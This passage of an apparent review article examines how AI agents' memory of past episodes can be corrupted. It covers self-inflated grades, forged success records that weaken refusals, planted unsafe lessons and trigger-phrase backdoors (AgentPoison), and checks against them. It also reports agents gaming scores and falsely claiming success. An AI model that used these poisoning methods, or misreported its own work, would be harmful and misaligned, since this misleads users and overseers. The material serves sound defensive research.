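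Another explanation is that similar questions tend to be hard for the same reasons. If the agent failed on three questions about a confusingly designed database, it will probably fail on the fourth whether or not it reads the earlier attempts. The researchers partly allowed for this by checking that the relationship held separately for simple, moderate and challenging questions, but these classes are broad enough that difficulty can still vary within each one.

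Their test of retrieval depth suggests that some of the problem remains. Without running the agent again, they worked out which records it would have retrieved at other depths and compared those with its actual errors. The slope of the error rate against the share of bad records was 0.38 for the four records the agent had read, and 0.44 for the nearest eight, four of which it had not read. Unread records can't have caused the errors, so part of the slope must reflect the questions themselves.

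Better evidence for the trust factor comes from an experiment that changed only the grades. The researchers lowered the grades of episodes that had failed certain automatic checks, and left the agent's retrieval rule and the text of the episodes the same. The agent's average accuracy over two runs rose from 54.0% to 56.9%, which means that it did use the grades, though the effect on overall accuracy was modest.

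### How errors feed back into the bank

Both factors describe a memory bank whose contents don't change. In use, an agent that copies a bad episode produces another bad one, grades it and stores it. The second theorem of Asadolahi and colleagues concerns where this process settles.

Call an episode trusted if the agent graded it as a success, and let $p$ be the share of trusted episodes that are in fact wrong. The model has four constants:

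- $e_0$ is the agent's error rate when its memory contains no bad trusted episodes.
- $\kappa$ is how steeply the error rate rises with $p$, so that the agent errs at a rate of $e = e_0 + \kappa p$, up to a maximum of 1.
- $\ell$ is the grader's leniency, the probability that it passes a wrong answer.
- $s$ is the grader's sensitivity, the probability that it passes a right one.

Among new episodes, a share $e\ell$ is wrong and passes, and a share $(1-e)s$ is right and passes. The wrong share of newly trusted episodes is therefore

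$$g(p) = \frac{e\,\ell}{e\,\ell + (1-e)\,s}.$$

The bank settles when new episodes have the same make-up as the old ones, that is, when $g(p) = p$. Clearing the fraction gives a quadratic equation:

$$\kappa(\ell - s)\,p^2 + \big(e_0(\ell - s) + s - \kappa\ell\big)\,p - e_0\ell = 0.$$

On BIRD, the researchers measured $\kappa = 0.38$, $\ell = 0.76$, $s = 0.90$ and $e_0 = 0.32$, so the agent passed about three quarters of its own wrong answers. With these values the equation becomes $-0.0532p^2 + 0.5664p - 0.2432 = 0$, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is $p = 0.448$. The table shows how a clean bank reaches this value if, at each step, the whole bank comes to have the same mix as its newest episodes.

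| Wrong share of trusted episodes | Agent's error rate | Wrong share of newly trusted episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.0% | 28.4% |
| 28.4% | 42.8% | 38.7% |
| 38.7% | 46.7% | 42.5% |
| 42.5% | 48.2% | 44.0% |
| 44.8% | 49.0% | 44.8% |

Without feedback ($\kappa = 0$), the process would stop after the first row, with 28% of trusted episodes wrong. With feedback, the share settles at 45%, 1.6 times as high. The observed share in the agent's actual bank was 42%.

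The share of trusted episodes that end up wrong depends heavily on the constants. If $\kappa$ were 0.6 and the other three stayed the same, the share would be 72%. At 0.68 it would be 100%, because a wholly bad memory would then make the agent fail every time. A stricter grader lowers the share. In the researchers' tests on factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. With Haiku's leniency of 0.31 and the other BIRD values, the share would settle at 18%.

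The agreement between 45% and 42% is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because the researchers measured the constants on the same run whose outcome the model predicts. The 28% figure also assumes that the agent would err only 32% of the time with a clean memory. That 32% comes from questions with no bad trusted episodes among their neighbours in the bank, and these were probably the easier questions.

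A version of the agent without memory answered 47.6% of the questions incorrectly. If it had graded itself with the same leniency and sensitivity, 43% of its trusted episodes would have been wrong, even with no feedback. The observed rate of 42% is therefore compatible with either strong feedback or almost none.

There is stronger evidence that the mechanism exists than for how large its effect is. When Xiong and colleagues corrected the driving agent's stored outputs, the agent improved at once. The tasks stayed the same, so their difficulty can't explain the improvement.

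### From misgrading to forgery

Asadolahi and colleagues study scores that the agent inflates by misjudging its own work, which they distinguish from poisoning by an outsider. Applying their results to forged scores is therefore an inference. It is a safe one for the retrieval factor if the system ranks by that kind of rule, because the calculation is the same whoever raised the score. The trust factor should also apply if the agent can't tell a forged score from its own.

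The feedback model applies less well here. With the BIRD values, the settled point is stable, and any small disturbance shrinks to a little over a third of its size at each step of the table. The model therefore implies that the effect of a single batch of forged episodes would slowly fade as the agent stored new ones. To change the memory bank permanently, an attacker would have to keep adding forged episodes or make the grader more lenient.

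This is only partly reassuring, because $p$ is an average over the whole bank. An attacker who forges three episodes about one supplier cares only about requests involving that supplier. If few such requests arrive, there will be few honest episodes to dilute the forged ones, and each time the agent copies a forged episode, it may store another episode that agrees with it.

An attacker may not need database access to get a high score. Besides their main attack, Srivastava and He tried to make their test agent record a success by itself, using a script that did no useful work but printed the messages the agent's software treats as signs of success. They left the results out of their evaluation because the attacker would need to run scripts and control all the output the agent sees.

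### Planted successes among ordinary records

In their main experiment, Srivastava and He planted false successes directly. They targeted DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the open-source framework MetaGPT, running on GPT-4o. The poisoned document created a store of 110 records, of which 100 described sound practice and 10 described unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation or sending data to an outside server. The planted records were tagged as validated and safe.

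The agent ranked stored records in two ways, by the words they shared with the request and by the similarity of their embeddings, and combined the top three from each list. Over 12 test requests it retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were planted.

The store happens to have the same make-up as the worked example, with 10 bad records and 100 good ones. In that example, raising the bad records' scores to the maximum gave them 9.1% of retrieval, the same share they would get if the agent picked records at random. The planted records took more than five times that share, but DataInterpreter didn't rank by score, so the tags can't have helped in the way the retrieval factor describes. The excess comes from the planted records' similarity to the requests.

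The choice of requests explains much of that similarity. Srivastava and He present the 12 requests as common workloads, but nearly all ask for speed or a shortcut, and each corresponds to one of the planted records. One asks the agent to bypass failing data quality checks, and another to publish a report from cached results without recomputing them. An agent asked to validate a dataset carefully would probably retrieve fewer planted records. The 47.9% is therefore closer to a figure for targeted requests than for all of an agent's work.

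The paper also reports only how many records the agent retrieved, not how often it followed them, although it concludes that the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts. The researchers did not repeat the test without the tags, so the experiment can't show whether the word "validated" made the agent trust a record more.

### Changing only the recorded outcome

A test of trust needs two records that differ only in how the task turned out. Han (2026) ran such a test in *The Envelope Layer* as part of a study of attacks between agents. In the attack, one agent asks another to install and call a tool that fetches and runs commands from the attacker's server. If the target complies, the attacker can read its files.

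Before the attack, Han put a single record of an earlier request of the same kind into the target's memory. The record had two versions, with the same date and description of the request. One ended with a statement that the agent had refused, and the other with a statement that the agent had called the tool and that everything had worked. In two further conditions, Han stored both records, once in each order.

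The attacks targeted the agents Claude Code and OpenClaw, both running on the model deepseek-v4-pro. In three of the four set-ups, a warning label marked messages from other agents as untrusted. In the fourth, the label only named the channel. In one set-up, the attacker also added a line claiming that the message came directly from the user. The table gives the share of runs in which the model failed to refuse the attack, with 20 runs per cell.

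| Set-up | No record | Refusal | Success | Success, then refusal | Refusal, then success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, warning label | 10% | 0% | 80% | 5% | 10% |
| Claude Code, warning label, attacker poses as user | 85% | 5% | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| OpenClaw, warning label | 10% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| OpenClaw, channel label only | 55% | 20% | 95% | 80% | 90% |
| All four | 40.0% | 6.2% | 81.2% | 41.2% | 43.8% |

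The attacker obtained the secret file in 67.5% of runs with a record of success and in none with a record of refusal. The record of success also overcame much of the warning label's protection. With the label still in place, Claude Code failed to refuse in 80% of runs, up from 10%.

This is a large effect from one clause, and ranking can't explain it because the memory held only that record. Han chose the four set-ups by their earlier results and did not rerun the condition without a record, so comparisons with that condition may be somewhat inaccurate. The comparison between success and refusal doesn't have this weakness because Han ran those two conditions alongside each other.

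When the agent had both a false record of success and a truthful record of a refusal, their effects roughly cancelled out in three of the set-ups, and their order made little difference. In the fourth, OpenClaw with the weaker label, the agent failed to refuse in 80% and 90% of runs, compared with 55% when it had no record. The truthful record may therefore offset the false one, but an owner can't rely on it.

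Han's experiment is only suggestive for agents that learn from scored episodes. The records gave the outcome as a sentence rather than a number, so the experiment does not show how an agent would respond to 0.9 instead of 0.2. Han also uses "failure" to mean that the attack failed because the agent judged the request and refused it, whereas a low score on the refund episode would mean that the agent tried a method and got a poor result. The contrast between the two records, "I agreed to this" and "I refused this", therefore concerns permission at least as much as performance. Han used only one model in the memory test and states that it was not a test of memory poisoning, since the researcher wrote the records and no attacker had to get them into the store.

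### False labels in a safety memory

A different design gave a much weaker effect. In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a guard that decides whether to let a request through to a model or agent. The guard stores what it learns from past attacks in cells. Each cell describes one method of attack and gives the conditions for blocking a request and for allowing a harmless one that looks similar. When a request arrives, the guard retrieves the closest cells, a language model acting as a critic discards those that don't apply, and the guard uses the rest to decide.

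The researchers poisoned this memory with false labels in two directions, at rates of 10% and 20%. They tested one attacker who could influence the guard only through its feedback and another who could write finished cells directly into the store. Both attacks used harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and harmless counterparts. The table shows the results at the 20% rate.

| Attacker | Harmful requests that got through, after harmful patterns were labelled safe | Harmless requests refused, after harmless patterns were labelled unsafe |
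|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 10.8% |
| Controls the feedback | 2.5% | 15.4% |
| Writes to the store | 2.1% | 32.1% |

Labelling harmless patterns as unsafe tripled the rate of false refusals when the attacker could write to the store, while labelling harmful patterns as safe had almost no effect. An attacker could therefore use mislabelling to make the guard useless for a chosen topic, but not to get harmful requests past it.

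Several differences may explain why a false label of "safe" failed here while a record of success worked well in Han's experiment. The planted cells rarely reached the guard, because they appeared in at most 9.2% of retrievals and the critic discarded between a third and 44% of those. Han's target had only one record in its memory, and it described the exact request the target was about to receive.

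The guard's task was also narrower. It had to judge whether a request was harmful, and Choi and colleagues gave it the cells as background that could inform its verdict but not overrule it. Han's agent had to decide whether to carry out a task, and it read a first-person account of having already done so. The researchers did not remove the safeguards one at a time in the poisoning test, so it isn't clear which of these explanations mattered most.

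Planted cells were rare in both directions of attack, yet only the "unsafe" labels changed the guard's behaviour much, so rarity alone can't explain the difference. A plausible reason is that a guard which already recognises a request as harmful has grounds to refuse it whatever a cell says, while a false warning about a borderline harmless request gives it a new reason to refuse. If so, a false score should do the most damage where the agent has no independent way of judging the method, as with the refund agent, whose wrong query raised no error.

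Choi and colleagues also tried limiting the influence of unvetted cells. Their retriever ranks each cell by its similarity to the request multiplied by a weight, and they lowered the weight of these cells from 1 to 0.1. The guard then retrieved none of the planted cells, and both error rates returned to about normal.

A weight of 0.1 effectively excludes unvetted cells whenever the store holds enough vetted ones to fill the top-k places. The similarity measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives 0.5 to two texts whose embeddings are at right angles. An unvetted cell that matches the request perfectly therefore scores 0.1, while a vetted cell on an unrelated subject scores 0.5. The excluded cells include any honest lessons that no one has checked yet.

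## Verifying a score before the agent relies on it

Vetting an episode means checking its score against other evidence. The table lists the five main ways to do this, from the one that is most mechanical and needs the fewest resources to the one that relies most on a model's judgement. It applies each to the refund episode, in which the agent gave itself a score of 0.9 for a wrong total.

| Check | What it compares | Result for the refund episode |
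|---|---|---|
| Enforce the range | The score with the lowest and highest values allowed | Passes, because 0.9 lies between 0 and 1 |
| Recompute from logs | The score with the one that the logged actions should have earned | Passes, if the rule rewards any query that runs and returns a plausible figure |
| Rerun the work | The old result with a new one | Passes, because the same query returns £48,200 again |
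| Consult outside evidence | The result with an independent source | Fails, if the finance ledger lists refunds by the date of payment |
| Ask another model | The episode with that model's own reading of the request | Uncertain, because the second model may misread the request in the same way |

The first two checks mainly protect against tampering. If an intruder raised a stored score from 0.2 to 0.9, recomputing it would expose the change, provided the intruder could not also edit the logs. Neither these checks nor a rerun would catch an honest mistake in the method.

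### Replaying the log

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a test that measures the gap between an agent's reported score and its real progress. The agent has to match orders with delivery records. Its score is the share of orders in its report that it has marked complete, and its tools allow it to drop orders from the report or to mark them complete without doing the work. Afterwards, software replays every logged action in a fresh copy of the environment and counts the required orders with a correct entry. That share is the true progress $T$, and the gap is

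$$G = \text{score} - T.$$

Three scripted episodes, each with six orders, get the same score for different reasons. In the first, the agent worked on all six orders but made mistakes in three. In the second, it did three and marked all six complete. In the third, it did three and dropped the others from the report. Each episode has a score of 1.0, true progress of 0.5 and a gap of 0.5. To tell them apart, the software undoes any suspicious step and recalculates the score. Restoring the dropped orders or clearing the unsupported marks lowers the score to 0.5. The episode with honest mistakes stays at 1.0 because there is nothing to undo.

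All three episodes should have a stored score of 0.5, whatever caused the gap. The cause matters when the owner decides whether to look for an attacker.

Measuring $T$ requires the correct entries, which a deployed agent doesn't have. Looking for known tricks in the log does not. On 60 episodes from an agent running Llama 3.1 8B, Kezendirane compared two simple rules, one for each trick, with language models that read the same logs:

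| Monitor | Attempts to game the score caught | Honest failures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, another prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |

The rules failed completely when the agent used a trick they did not cover, adding easy orders to its report to raise the share of orders completed. Gemini flagged none of 25 such episodes, although it usually described the extra orders correctly. Llama flagged all 25 when it read the plain log, but it wrongly said that the agent had removed orders.

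Scores can also be too low. In a later set of runs with a smaller agent, 160 of 162 honest failures scored below the agent's true progress, because the agent had done correct work without marking it complete. A memory that discards low-scoring episodes would lose that work.

### Why rescaling cannot help

Asadolahi and colleagues prove that when an agent grades itself too generously, lowering all its scores can't separate good episodes from bad ones. Suppose a rule replaces each stored score $Q$ with $g(Q)$. If a wrong refund total and a correct delivery count both score 0.9, both scores become $g(0.9)$. And if $g$ preserves the order of the scores, an agent that ranks by score retrieves the same records as before.

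They confirmed this on 50 factual answers, where the rank correlation between the agent's grades and the truth was −0.08. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. Subtracting the mean, stretching the range and similar adjustments did not change the correlation. Two curves fitted using the true answers raised it only to 0.08 and 0.10. An agent needs evidence about the episodes themselves to distinguish two that have the same score.

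### Asking another model

Another model could provide that evidence, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. For each episode, let $U$ be its true worth, $Q$ the agent's grade and $V$ the checker's score. The grader's bias is $b = Q - U$ and the checker's error is $\nu = V - U$. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that for a checker to be useful, $V$ must correlate strongly with $U$, and the correlation between $\nu$ and $b$ must be near zero so that the checker doesn't repeat the grader's errors.

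A short calculation explains the second requirement. Suppose the software moves each stored score a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the checker's score. Write the checker's error as $\nu = \beta b + \eta$, where $\beta$ measures how far it repeats the grader's bias and $\eta$ is unrelated error. The variance of the remaining bias is

$$\mathrm{Var}(b') = \big(1 - \alpha(1-\beta)\big)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b) + \alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\eta).$$

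If $\mathrm{Var}(b) = 1$ and $\mathrm{Var}(\eta) = 0.25$, the best choice of $\alpha$ removes 80% of the variance when $\beta = 0$ and 50% when $\beta = 0.5$. When $\beta = 1$, every adjustment makes the scores worse.

The researchers then compared checkers on 300 factual answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written and graded. Each checker could only lower scores. Before any correction, the stored scores correlated with the truth at 0.22.

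| Checker | Correlation with truth | Correlation with the grader's bias | Stored scores' correlation with truth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, answering again | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Same model, as a hostile judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Panel of the three GPT-5.4 models, averaged | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
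| Checker that reads retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

GPT-5.4, the strongest single judge, improved the stored scores by 0.10. The panel of three judges improved them by 0.05, and the checker with retrieved evidence improved them by 0.59. Correcting the scores with the true answers would have improved them by 0.75. Even with the best possible weighting of the three judges, which the researchers could find only by using the true answers, the panel reached only 0.42 with the truth and 0.30 with the bias. When all three judges agreed, they were right 21% of the time.

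The result is weaker evidence against model judges than it first appears. All three outside judges belong to one model family, so a panel drawn from several developers might make more varied mistakes. The questions were also unusually hard for the agent, which had marked 144 answers as correct when only 15 were. Part of the correlation with the bias follows from the definitions, because both errors are measured against the same truth. Even a checker that gave every answer the same score would show some correlation. Finally, finding evidence for a short factual question comes close to finding the answer, and many agent tasks have no such source of evidence.

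But model judges have also done poorly on whole agent runs. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs from eight model families on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In 36% of them, the agent claimed to have succeeded. Five judge models tried to tell these false claims from real successes. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65 under any prompt, even when given the full task specification.

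The judges gave completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 1, to runs that ended with confident words such as "successfully", regardless of what had happened in the run. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. However, it must be trained on past runs with known outcomes, and an attacker who learned which words it relies on could avoid them.

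False claims also made up a much smaller share of failures where someone else could check the result. The share was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can see whether the device works, compared with 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks. Only telecom has this check, so something else about that domain may explain part of the difference.

### Checks that need no reference answer

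An *answer-free check* tests a stored result without knowing the right answer. Asadolahi and colleagues built three of them into LUCID, a method for agents that write database queries. It flags an episode if:

- the query fails, runs out of time or gives different results when run twice;
- the query returns nothing, or only empty values, when the question expects an answer;
- the query filters on a name or similar text that does not appear in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from another episode.

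LUCID changes the grade of a flagged episode from 1 to 0 and leaves its content unchanged, so the agent can still read it as a failed attempt. The checks run as ordinary code, without a model. Across three memory banks, they raised 649 flags, and 90% were correct. About 46% of all episodes were wrong, so random flags would have been correct about half as often.

LUCID produced the rise in accuracy described earlier when the researchers changed only the stored grades on the 1,534 BIRD questions. The table shows the result for each run, with the questions in a different order each time.

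| Agent | First run | Second run | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Self-graded memory | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Self-graded memory with LUCID | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

Self-graded memory scored 1.6 points higher than no memory, and LUCID raised the gain to 4.5. LUCID's improvement over self-graded memory was 1.9 points in one run (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.6) and 3.9 in the other (2.1 to 5.6). The evidence that LUCID helps is fairly strong, but two runs on one benchmark are weak evidence of how much it would help elsewhere.

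Software can check the work of other kinds of agents in similar ways. It can compile and test code, verify that a cited page exists and supports the claim, or check that the units in a calculation agree. These checks miss many errors. For example, the refund query passes all three of LUCID's checks because it runs, returns a figure and filters only on the month in the question.

### How precise a check must be

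A check that misses many bad episodes can still be worth using if most of its flags are correct. Let $\rho$ be its precision, the share of flagged episodes that really are wrong. Lowering the grade of a wrong episode brings an average gain $g$, and lowering the grade of a good one causes an average loss $h$. The expected effect of one flag is

$$\rho g - (1-\rho)h,$$

which is positive when

$$\rho > \frac{h}{g+h}.$$

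Suppose demoting a wrong refund episode prevents 0.2 future errors on average, while demoting a good one causes 0.3. Demoting flagged episodes then reduces errors only if the precision of the flags exceeds 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 60%. At 90% precision, demoting 100 flagged episodes prevents 90 × 0.2 = 18 errors and causes 10 × 0.3 = 3, a net reduction of 15. At 50% precision, it prevents 10 errors and causes 15, a net increase of 5.

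Asadolahi and colleagues use a threshold of 50%, which assumes that demoting a bad episode helps as much as losing a good one hurts ($g = h$). At 90% precision, LUCID would do more harm than good only if losing a good episode hurt more than nine times as much as demoting a bad one helped. That could happen when the bank holds only one good episode on a subject.

### Getting a bad episode past the checks

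The 90% describes mistakes the agent made by itself, and the researchers did not test LUCID against an attacker. The checks would probably catch some known attacks, such as a MINJA record whose query filters on a patient the question doesn't name. But an attacker who knew the three checks could aim for an error like the one in the refund episode, with a query that runs, returns a figure and uses only values from the question. Low recall does little harm when errors are random, but an attacker could deliberately choose errors that the checks miss.

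An attacker might also lower the checker's precision by asking questions whose correct answer looks like an error, such as an empty list, so that the checker flags good episodes. A checker that consults outside evidence, such as web pages or shared documents, is only as reliable as the people who can edit that evidence, so the evidence should come from a source the attacker can't write to.

### True scores that teach the wrong lesson

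Even a perfect check of the result can leave a harmful episode in memory. Suppose an agent is asked for the total refunds paid in February, but it adds up the refunds on orders placed in February. If the two sets of refunds happen to be the same, the total matches the finance ledger and the episode correctly earns a score of 1. The agent then uses the same method in March, when the two sets differ, and gets the wrong answer.

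*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an attack on agents that draw lessons from experience. The attacker is an ordinary user who submits ten cases through normal conversation. Each case contains a problem, a solution meant to be correct for it but unreliable elsewhere, and a story about the disaster that follows if the agent does otherwise. When the agent reflects on the cases, it writes itself a general rule. In the paper's travel example, stories of trips ruined by storms lead the agent to check the weather before any booking, even for an indoor meeting.

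The attack was tested on 350 questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), 350 from MedQA (medical exams) and 114 requests from ToolAlpaca (tool use). The table shows accuracy for two of the agents.

| Agent and task | No memory | Honest memory | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain with GPT-4o, mathematics | 90.6% | 92.9% | 38.6% |
| LangChain with GPT-4o, medicine | 83.7% | 85.7% | 44.9% |
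| LangChain with GPT-4o, tools | 93.0% | 99.1% | 87.7% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, mathematics | 96.0% | 98.9% | 28.6% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, medicine | 91.7% | 93.1% | 69.4% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, tools | 98.3% | 100% | 96.5% |

The attack on the tool tasks aimed to waste resources, and it more than doubled the number of steps per request for both agents. With GPT-4o, the agent applied the planted rule to 59% of the mathematics questions, 52% of the medical questions and 72% of the tool requests.

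The correct solutions contributed little to the attack's success. With the problem and solution but no disaster story, the attack success rates were 15%, 10% and 18%. So the experiment mainly measures how strongly an invented threat affects an agent's reflections, and provides less evidence about the danger of sound episodes that don't generalise.

Some of the printed cases also fit the description "locally correct" poorly. In one medical case, the solution diagnoses Crohn disease, but the correct answer according to the disaster story was ulcerative colitis, so checking the answer would lead to the solution being rejected. The disasters are also claims by the user with no matching event in the agent's logs, so a memory that stored only what the agent had observed would leave them out. Wang and colleagues did not test that defence.

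In tests on mathematics, a language model that screened inputs and memories for harmful, false or illogical content lowered the attack's success rate from 59% to 40%, and those of four earlier attacks, including MINJA, to below 15%. Two other defences targeted the step where the agent generalises from cases to a rule. Having the agent search for more varied cases before writing a rule lowered the attack's success rate to 37% on mathematics, 27% on medicine and 46% on tools, and having several agents debate the rule lowered it to 29%, 21% and 31%. Mixing in ordinary cases also helped, because the attack had little effect when the attacker's cases made up only a small part of what the agent reflected on.

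*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether a lesson transfers. The agent adopts each candidate lesson temporarily and tries it on three sets of tasks: ones where it should help, ones that look similar but where it may not apply, and ones the agent already solves. The agent stores the lesson only if it improves results enough on the first set, fails rarely enough on the second and does little enough damage on the third. If the failures are confined to certain situations, the agent may narrow the lesson once and test it again. For the refund method, the second set would need to include a month with a refund on an older order.

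Of the lessons that passed, 3.6% were still harmful. This is promising, but every test task needs an outcome that software can verify, and the tasks must include the situation in which the lesson fails. The main results concern the agent's own overgeneralised lessons, so they don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who picks a rare exception.

A correct result can also hide a faulty procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for runs in which the agent reaches the right final state but breaks a rule on the way, for example by skipping a required policy check. Advani cites its finding that 27% to 78% of the successes reported on a customer-service benchmark involved such violations. A model judge identified the violations, and when the researchers checked all 131 airline cases by hand, they confirmed about 95% of them. An agent that stores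 these runs as successes may copy the violation along with the method.

### When success means only that the action worked

Some scores don't measure whether the content is true. *Weighted Memory Tree* (Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton, 2026) describes a memory that arranges an agent's actions as a tree of tasks and subtasks. An action scores 0.75 if it succeeds and 0.30 if it fails. In a worked example, the agent looks up who wrote a research paper. An unofficial copy of the page lists a single, false author, and the official PDF gives the full list. Both records get 0.75 because both lookups ran without a problem.

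The false record can lose influence later. A record's score falls each time the record is available but the agent does not choose it, and the drop grows with each consecutive miss. With a decay rate of 0.9 (an invented figure), three misses in a row would lower a score of 0.75 to 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.9² × 0.9³, or about 0.40. This helps only if the agent prefers the correct record. If it picks the false one, the count of misses returns to zero.

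Dao and colleagues tested the system on 100 scenarios with 1,118 memory entries, 409 of them poisoned. They define attack success rate as the share of critical reasoning steps that the poison compromised, and their retrieval figure as the poisoned share of everything the agent selected.

| Memory | Attack success | Poisoned share of selected records | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in sequence | 99.5% | 24.6% | 18.3% |
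| Tree without scores | 63.1% | 12.5% | 43.1% |
| Tree without folding or suppression of old branches | 60.1% | 15.8% | 45.1% |
| Tree without selection of individual records | 68.0% | 13.9% | 39.3% |
| Full system | 41.9% | 9.7% | 57.5% |

Removing the scores raised attack success from 42% to 63%, so scores that record only whether an action worked still gave some protection. The results don't separate poisoned records marked as failures, which start with a low score, from those marked as successes. An attacker would aim for records marked as successes, and the scores should help less against those.

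The reported latencies also raise a doubt about the test, because they are about a tenth of a millisecond or less, far too short for a language model to respond. Either they cover only the memory software, or the test simulated the agent's decisions. If the decisions were simulated, the percentages are weak evidence of how a real model would treat the poisoned records.

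## How retrieval is steered

A false score does harm only when the agent retrieves the record that carries it. Under plain similarity search, retrieval depends on how the stored request is worded, and whoever writes the record chooses that wording. Srivastava and He observe that the agent then treats similarity as a stand-in for reliability, retrieving a record because it resembles the current request and imitating it as a proven method. But cosine similarity only compares two texts, so it doesn't reflect who wrote the record or whether its method worked.

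### One record at the centre of many requests

Suppose staff ask the sales agent three different questions about refunds, and the embeddings of any two have a cosine similarity of 0.715. The bank holds one honest record for each question, worded exactly like the question, and the agent retrieves two records per request (k = 2). An attacker adds one record whose embedding lies at the centre of the three questions' embeddings, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to each.

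| Stored record | Request A | Request B | Request C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest record for A | 1.00 | 0.715 | 0.715 |
| Honest record for B | 0.715 | 1.00 | 0.715 |
| Honest record for C | 0.715 | 0.715 | 1.00 |
| Planted record | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

For every request, the matching honest record ranks first and the planted record second. The attacker wrote one record in four, but that record fills three of the six retrieved places.

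The advantage holds for larger groups. If $n$ requests all have a cosine similarity of $r$ to one another, with $r$ between 0 and 1, each has a similarity to their common centre of

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}},$$

which is always greater than $r$. With $n = 3$ and $r = 0.715$, $c$ is 0.90. With 100 such requests, it is still 0.85, so one planted record among 101 would take second place every time. Real requests are not so evenly spaced, and a single record would cover fewer of them.

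The planted record never ranks first, so an agent that retrieves only one record would not retrieve it. If every request had two honest records with a similarity above 0.90, the planted record would also fall outside the top two, but it would still be retrieved at k = 3. Sunil and colleagues saw the same pattern when they re-tested MINJA.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, write the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker chooses a record $m$ to achieve

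$$\max_{m}\; \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D}\big[\cos(E(q), E(m))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{LLM}(q, M_k(q)) = a^{*}.$$

Here $D$ is the range of requests the attacker cares about, $E$ is the embedding model, $M_k(q)$ is the set of retrieved records and $a^{*}$ is the action the attacker wants. In the refund example, a record at the centre has an average similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.81 for an exact copy of one question.

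A poisoned record can be retrieved without a high average similarity to requests, and a high average doesn't guarantee retrieval, because retrieval depends on rank. If the agent retrieves the top k records, one with a similarity of 0.90 is missed when k honest records score 0.95, while one with 0.60 is retrieved when all other records score lower. An attacker can therefore either compete with honest records near ordinary requests or steer retrieval to a region of the embedding space that has no honest records.

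### Attacks that wait for a phrase

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) used the second approach in *AgentPoison*. Each record they planted contains an ordinary request with a short phrase, called the *trigger*, inserted into it, followed by a harmful action such as a sudden stop for a self-driving car. The agent behaves normally until a request contains the trigger, and then it retrieves the planted records.

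The attacker needs a good deal of access. They must be able to add a few records directly to the store, and they use the agent's own embedding model to design the trigger phrase. The trigger must also appear in a later request. The attacker might send that request themselves or hide the trigger in a document that the victim asks the agent to read.

Let $q \oplus t$ be the request $q$ with the trigger $t$ inserted, $c_1, \dots, c_N$ the centres of the clusters that ordinary requests form, and $\bar{e}_t$ the average embedding of the triggered requests. Two distances describe a trigger:

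$$D_{\text{out}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{q,\,n} \lVert E(q \oplus t) - c_n \rVert, \qquad D_{\text{in}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{q} \lVert E(q \oplus t) - \bar{e}_t \rVert.$$

The attacker wants triggered requests to lie far from ordinary ones (large $D_{\text{out}}$) and close to one another (small $D_{\text{in}}$). The model must also be likely enough to take the harmful action after reading the records, and the triggered request must read naturally.

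Chen and colleagues tested this on three agents, each with two language models (GPT-3.5 and Llama 3) and two kinds of retriever. They counted retrieval as successful only if every retrieved record was poisoned. The percentages below are averages over the four combinations of model and retriever.

| Agent | Records in the store | Planted records | Retrieval success | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
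| Agent-Driver (self-driving) | About 23,000 | 20 | 81.2% | 57.5% |
| ReAct (question answering) | About 10,000 | 4 | 63.8% | 68.5% |
| EHRAgent (health records) | 700 | 2 | 98.4% | 61.6% |

Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point on average. Chen and colleagues report a success rate of over 80% on each agent with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. This summary overstates their results, because the 80% refers to retrieval and the question-answering agent did not reach it. EHRAgent's store also had two poisoned records among 700, which is nearly 0.3%.

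The outcome figures are also hard to interpret. When EHRAgent ran on Llama 3, it took the planted action in at most 22% of the cases where retrieval succeeded, yet the harmful outcome occurred in about two thirds of all cases. Many of these outcomes must have had a cause other than the planted action.

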